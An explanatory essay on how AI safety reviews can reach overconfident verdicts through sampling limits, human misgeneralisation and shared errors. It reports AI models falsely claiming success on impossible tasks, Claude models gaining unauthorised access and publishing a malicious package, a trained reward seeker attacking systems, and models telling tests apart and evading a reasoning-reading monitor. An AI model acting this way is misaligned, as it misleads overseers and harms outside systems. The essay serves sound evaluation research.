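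If the 1,000 deployments were a random sample and the reviewers missed nothing, the agent probably fails in fewer than 0.3% of such deployments. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record. But suppose a tenth of the hospital's deployments change the structure of a live patient database, a task that never came up in the reviews. The clean record puts no upper limit on failures at that task, so the agent could fail in about 10% of the hospital's deployments without contradicting anything the reviewers saw.

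### How people generalise from the answers they have seen

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

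For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. So the researchers focused on pairs where a change was likely, and trained a small language model to predict when people's expectations would change. On average, the model predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with the performance of eight models. Each question scores b if the model got it right and α(1 − b) if it got it wrong. Here b is the probability people would give to a right answer, and α sets how much wrong answers count. This suits someone who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%. The averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, include these:

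| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. The researchers concluded that when the stakes are high, more capable models can lead people to expect too much of them. People see more right answers from a stronger model, and can generalise from those to questions it can't answer.

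The differences at 99% are small, though. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and for all three models in the table, people would have put the chance of a right answer on those questions at a little over 60%. The expectations were also predictions from the small model, and each score came from only 500 pairs of questions, so the ranking is weak evidence.

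The individual failures are more convincing. Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would get a nearly identical question right, but it didn't.

Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After a short trial, someone might use the first for arithmetic and the second for all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model answers all its questions correctly and the second answers two thirds of its questions correctly.

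### What has changed with newer models

All of those models are now obsolete, but the best current ones still have unexpected gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, and these five averaged 85.8%. So in about one group in seven, at least one of the 16 answers would be wrong. The failure rate in everyday use should be lower, because the researchers had selected questions that earlier models sometimes failed.

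If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Someone who repeats a question the model can answer will therefore keep getting right answers, and would learn more by trying a different kind of question.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how accurate people expected a simulated AI to be. The researchers controlled its actual accuracy, and 240 participants used it for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

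The researchers treat judging each task afresh as the rational response. That seems too strict, since one system's abilities at different tasks may well be related. The second finding is more worrying. As people saw results, they revised their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone who should have lowered an estimate from 80% to 60% would have lowered it only to about 70%.

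Earlier work also found that people overestimate how closely an AI's abilities are related. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected the abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence against this. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could predict a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but did poorly at predicting a language model's. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people assume the same tasks are difficult for AI as for humans, which may be one reason for these errors.

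### How careful research could reach the wrong verdict

Developers know that a few good answers prove little, so they gather many kinds of evidence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could still produce a dangerously confident mistake. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research meant to show that the next, more capable agent is safe. They assume that no agent is deliberately sabotaging the work. Their argument has six steps:

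1. Developers can't give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.
2. Someone must then judge how much these results reveal about the real system. There is no clear standard for a right answer, and people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.
3. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce research that looks right to people. The errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
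4. Separate pieces of research can share an error. Agents may have the same training, reviewers the same biases, and experiments the same assumptions. Ten papers might all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave.
5. If the overall assessment counts the ten papers as independent evidence, it will be far too confident, even if each paper is correct apart from the uncertainty it admits.
6. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, the developer may discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

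Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. They cite evidence that agents misreport their work. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But researchers caught those claims, so the figure doesn't measure how many subtler errors go unnoticed.

Human researchers share errors too. Many nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to be harder to check than human research because there will be more of it, its mistakes may not resemble human ones, and people may be unable to follow some of its arguments.

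### Five reviews with one shared cause of error

Suppose five reviews each have a 10% chance of passing an unsafe system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they share the same error, that chance can be as high as 10%.

Now suppose half of each review's errors come from a single cause that misleads all five reviews, such as a test report that leaves out the failures. This cause occurs 5% of the time, and every review is then wrong. All five can also go wrong for separate reasons, but so rarely that the total stays at about 5%. Each review is as accurate as before, but all five now fail together 5,000 times as often.

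To see what this does to a safety claim, suppose one system in five is unsafe and safe systems always pass.

| Reviews the system has passed | Chance that all of them pass an unsafe system | Chance that a system that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 2.4% |
| Five, with independent errors | 0.001% | 0.00025% |
| Five, with half of the errors shared | 5% | 1.2% |

With the shared cause, four extra reviews only halve the remaining risk, and another 45 of the same kind would barely change it. Majority votes among raters have the same weakness.

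The numbers are invented, but a much smaller overlap would still matter. If only 1% of each review's errors were shared, all five reviews would fail together about once in 1,000 cases, 100 times as often as independent reviews would. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven alignment techniques, points out that layering extra techniques adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

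### A first reading that turned out to be wrong

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warned that developers might overestimate how well a powerful system's goals match human interests, and deploy it without recognising the danger. They were concerned with systems whose effects humanity could not stop or reverse. They called for "a rigorous scientific discipline" that could recognise misalignment, including in systems that deceive people.

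Without such a discipline, a team has to interpret its safety experiments by intuition. Daily contact with a system that behaves well can make people more comfortable with it, and years of work on a design give them a reason to keep going, but neither is evidence of how the system will behave in a new setting.

In 2026, Anthropic had to revise its first interpretation of a safety failure. During hacking exercises, four of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

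Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated.

Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic assumed the model believed this. Researchers then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

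The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change significantly until it received a message stating outright that the target was live. Anthropic now says the reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

### What can break the dependence

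Shared errors are not inevitable, and the most direct way to find them is to check outcomes. Whether a deployment worked doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's report, so a developer can compare the reviewers' verdicts with what the service did. But this works only if the outcome is visible and somebody can repair the damage. The hospital can restore a test database, but it can't undo a wrong dose caused by a corrupted record.

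Unfamiliar tests also help. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader to satisfy, but it attacked outside systems in simulated hacking tests that offered a high score for misbehaviour. Reviewers who ran only the first kind of test would have approved the model, even if they had repeated the test many times. The researchers had an advantage, though, because they knew how they had trained the model and what to look for.

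Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method that profiles a model's strengths and weaknesses to predict how it will perform on unfamiliar tasks. Such a profile could replace some of the guesswork found in Vafa and colleagues' survey. But it predicts only whether a model can do a task, and a model that can update patient records safely might still take a harmful shortcut.

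Even a new test may not resemble real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI found that models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary use when asked to, although better test environments had removed some of the clues.

Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was fake. The results suggest an improvement, but they can't show what those models would do on the real internet.

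Using several methods helps most when each relies on different evidence. One of Anthropic's new automatic monitors read the model's reasoning and missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it classified the setting as simulated. Another, designed to block escapes from a test environment, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An additional monitor that also read the reasoning might have made the same mistake as the first.

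A developer can estimate how much two methods' errors overlap by trying both on systems known to be unsafe. If each method misses 10 systems out of 100 and their errors are independent, they should both miss about one of the same systems. If half of each method's errors are shared, they should both miss about five. This extends planted test cases from single actions to whole systems. The test can't reveal an error shared by everyone who designed the unsafe systems, because they won't build an example of a fault they haven't thought of.

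### Questions to ask about a safety claim

Someone who hears that reviewers found a system safe can ask:

1. **What did people look at themselves?** Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of internal AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. A claim based on such a process is largely a claim about the monitors.
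2. **How did the reviewers choose their cases?** A random sample of 1,000 can rule out common failures of the kind it contains. A selection of successful demonstrations can't.
3. **What is different about the new setting?** For the hospital, one difference is the live patient database. Did any test change that fact and keep the rest the same?
4. **Would the reviewers have noticed an unsafe system?** They should be able to say how many known faults they caught, and how many of those looked like normal work.
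5. **What could make all the reviews wrong at once?** Five teams that read the same AI-written summary may provide little more evidence than one.
6. **Who checked the outcome?** The evidence should come from the service or the database and not only from the agent's report.
7. **Could the system tell that it was in a test?** If so, its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.
8. **What happens if the verdict is wrong?** The hospital needs to know who would notice, how soon, and whether they could still reverse the damage.
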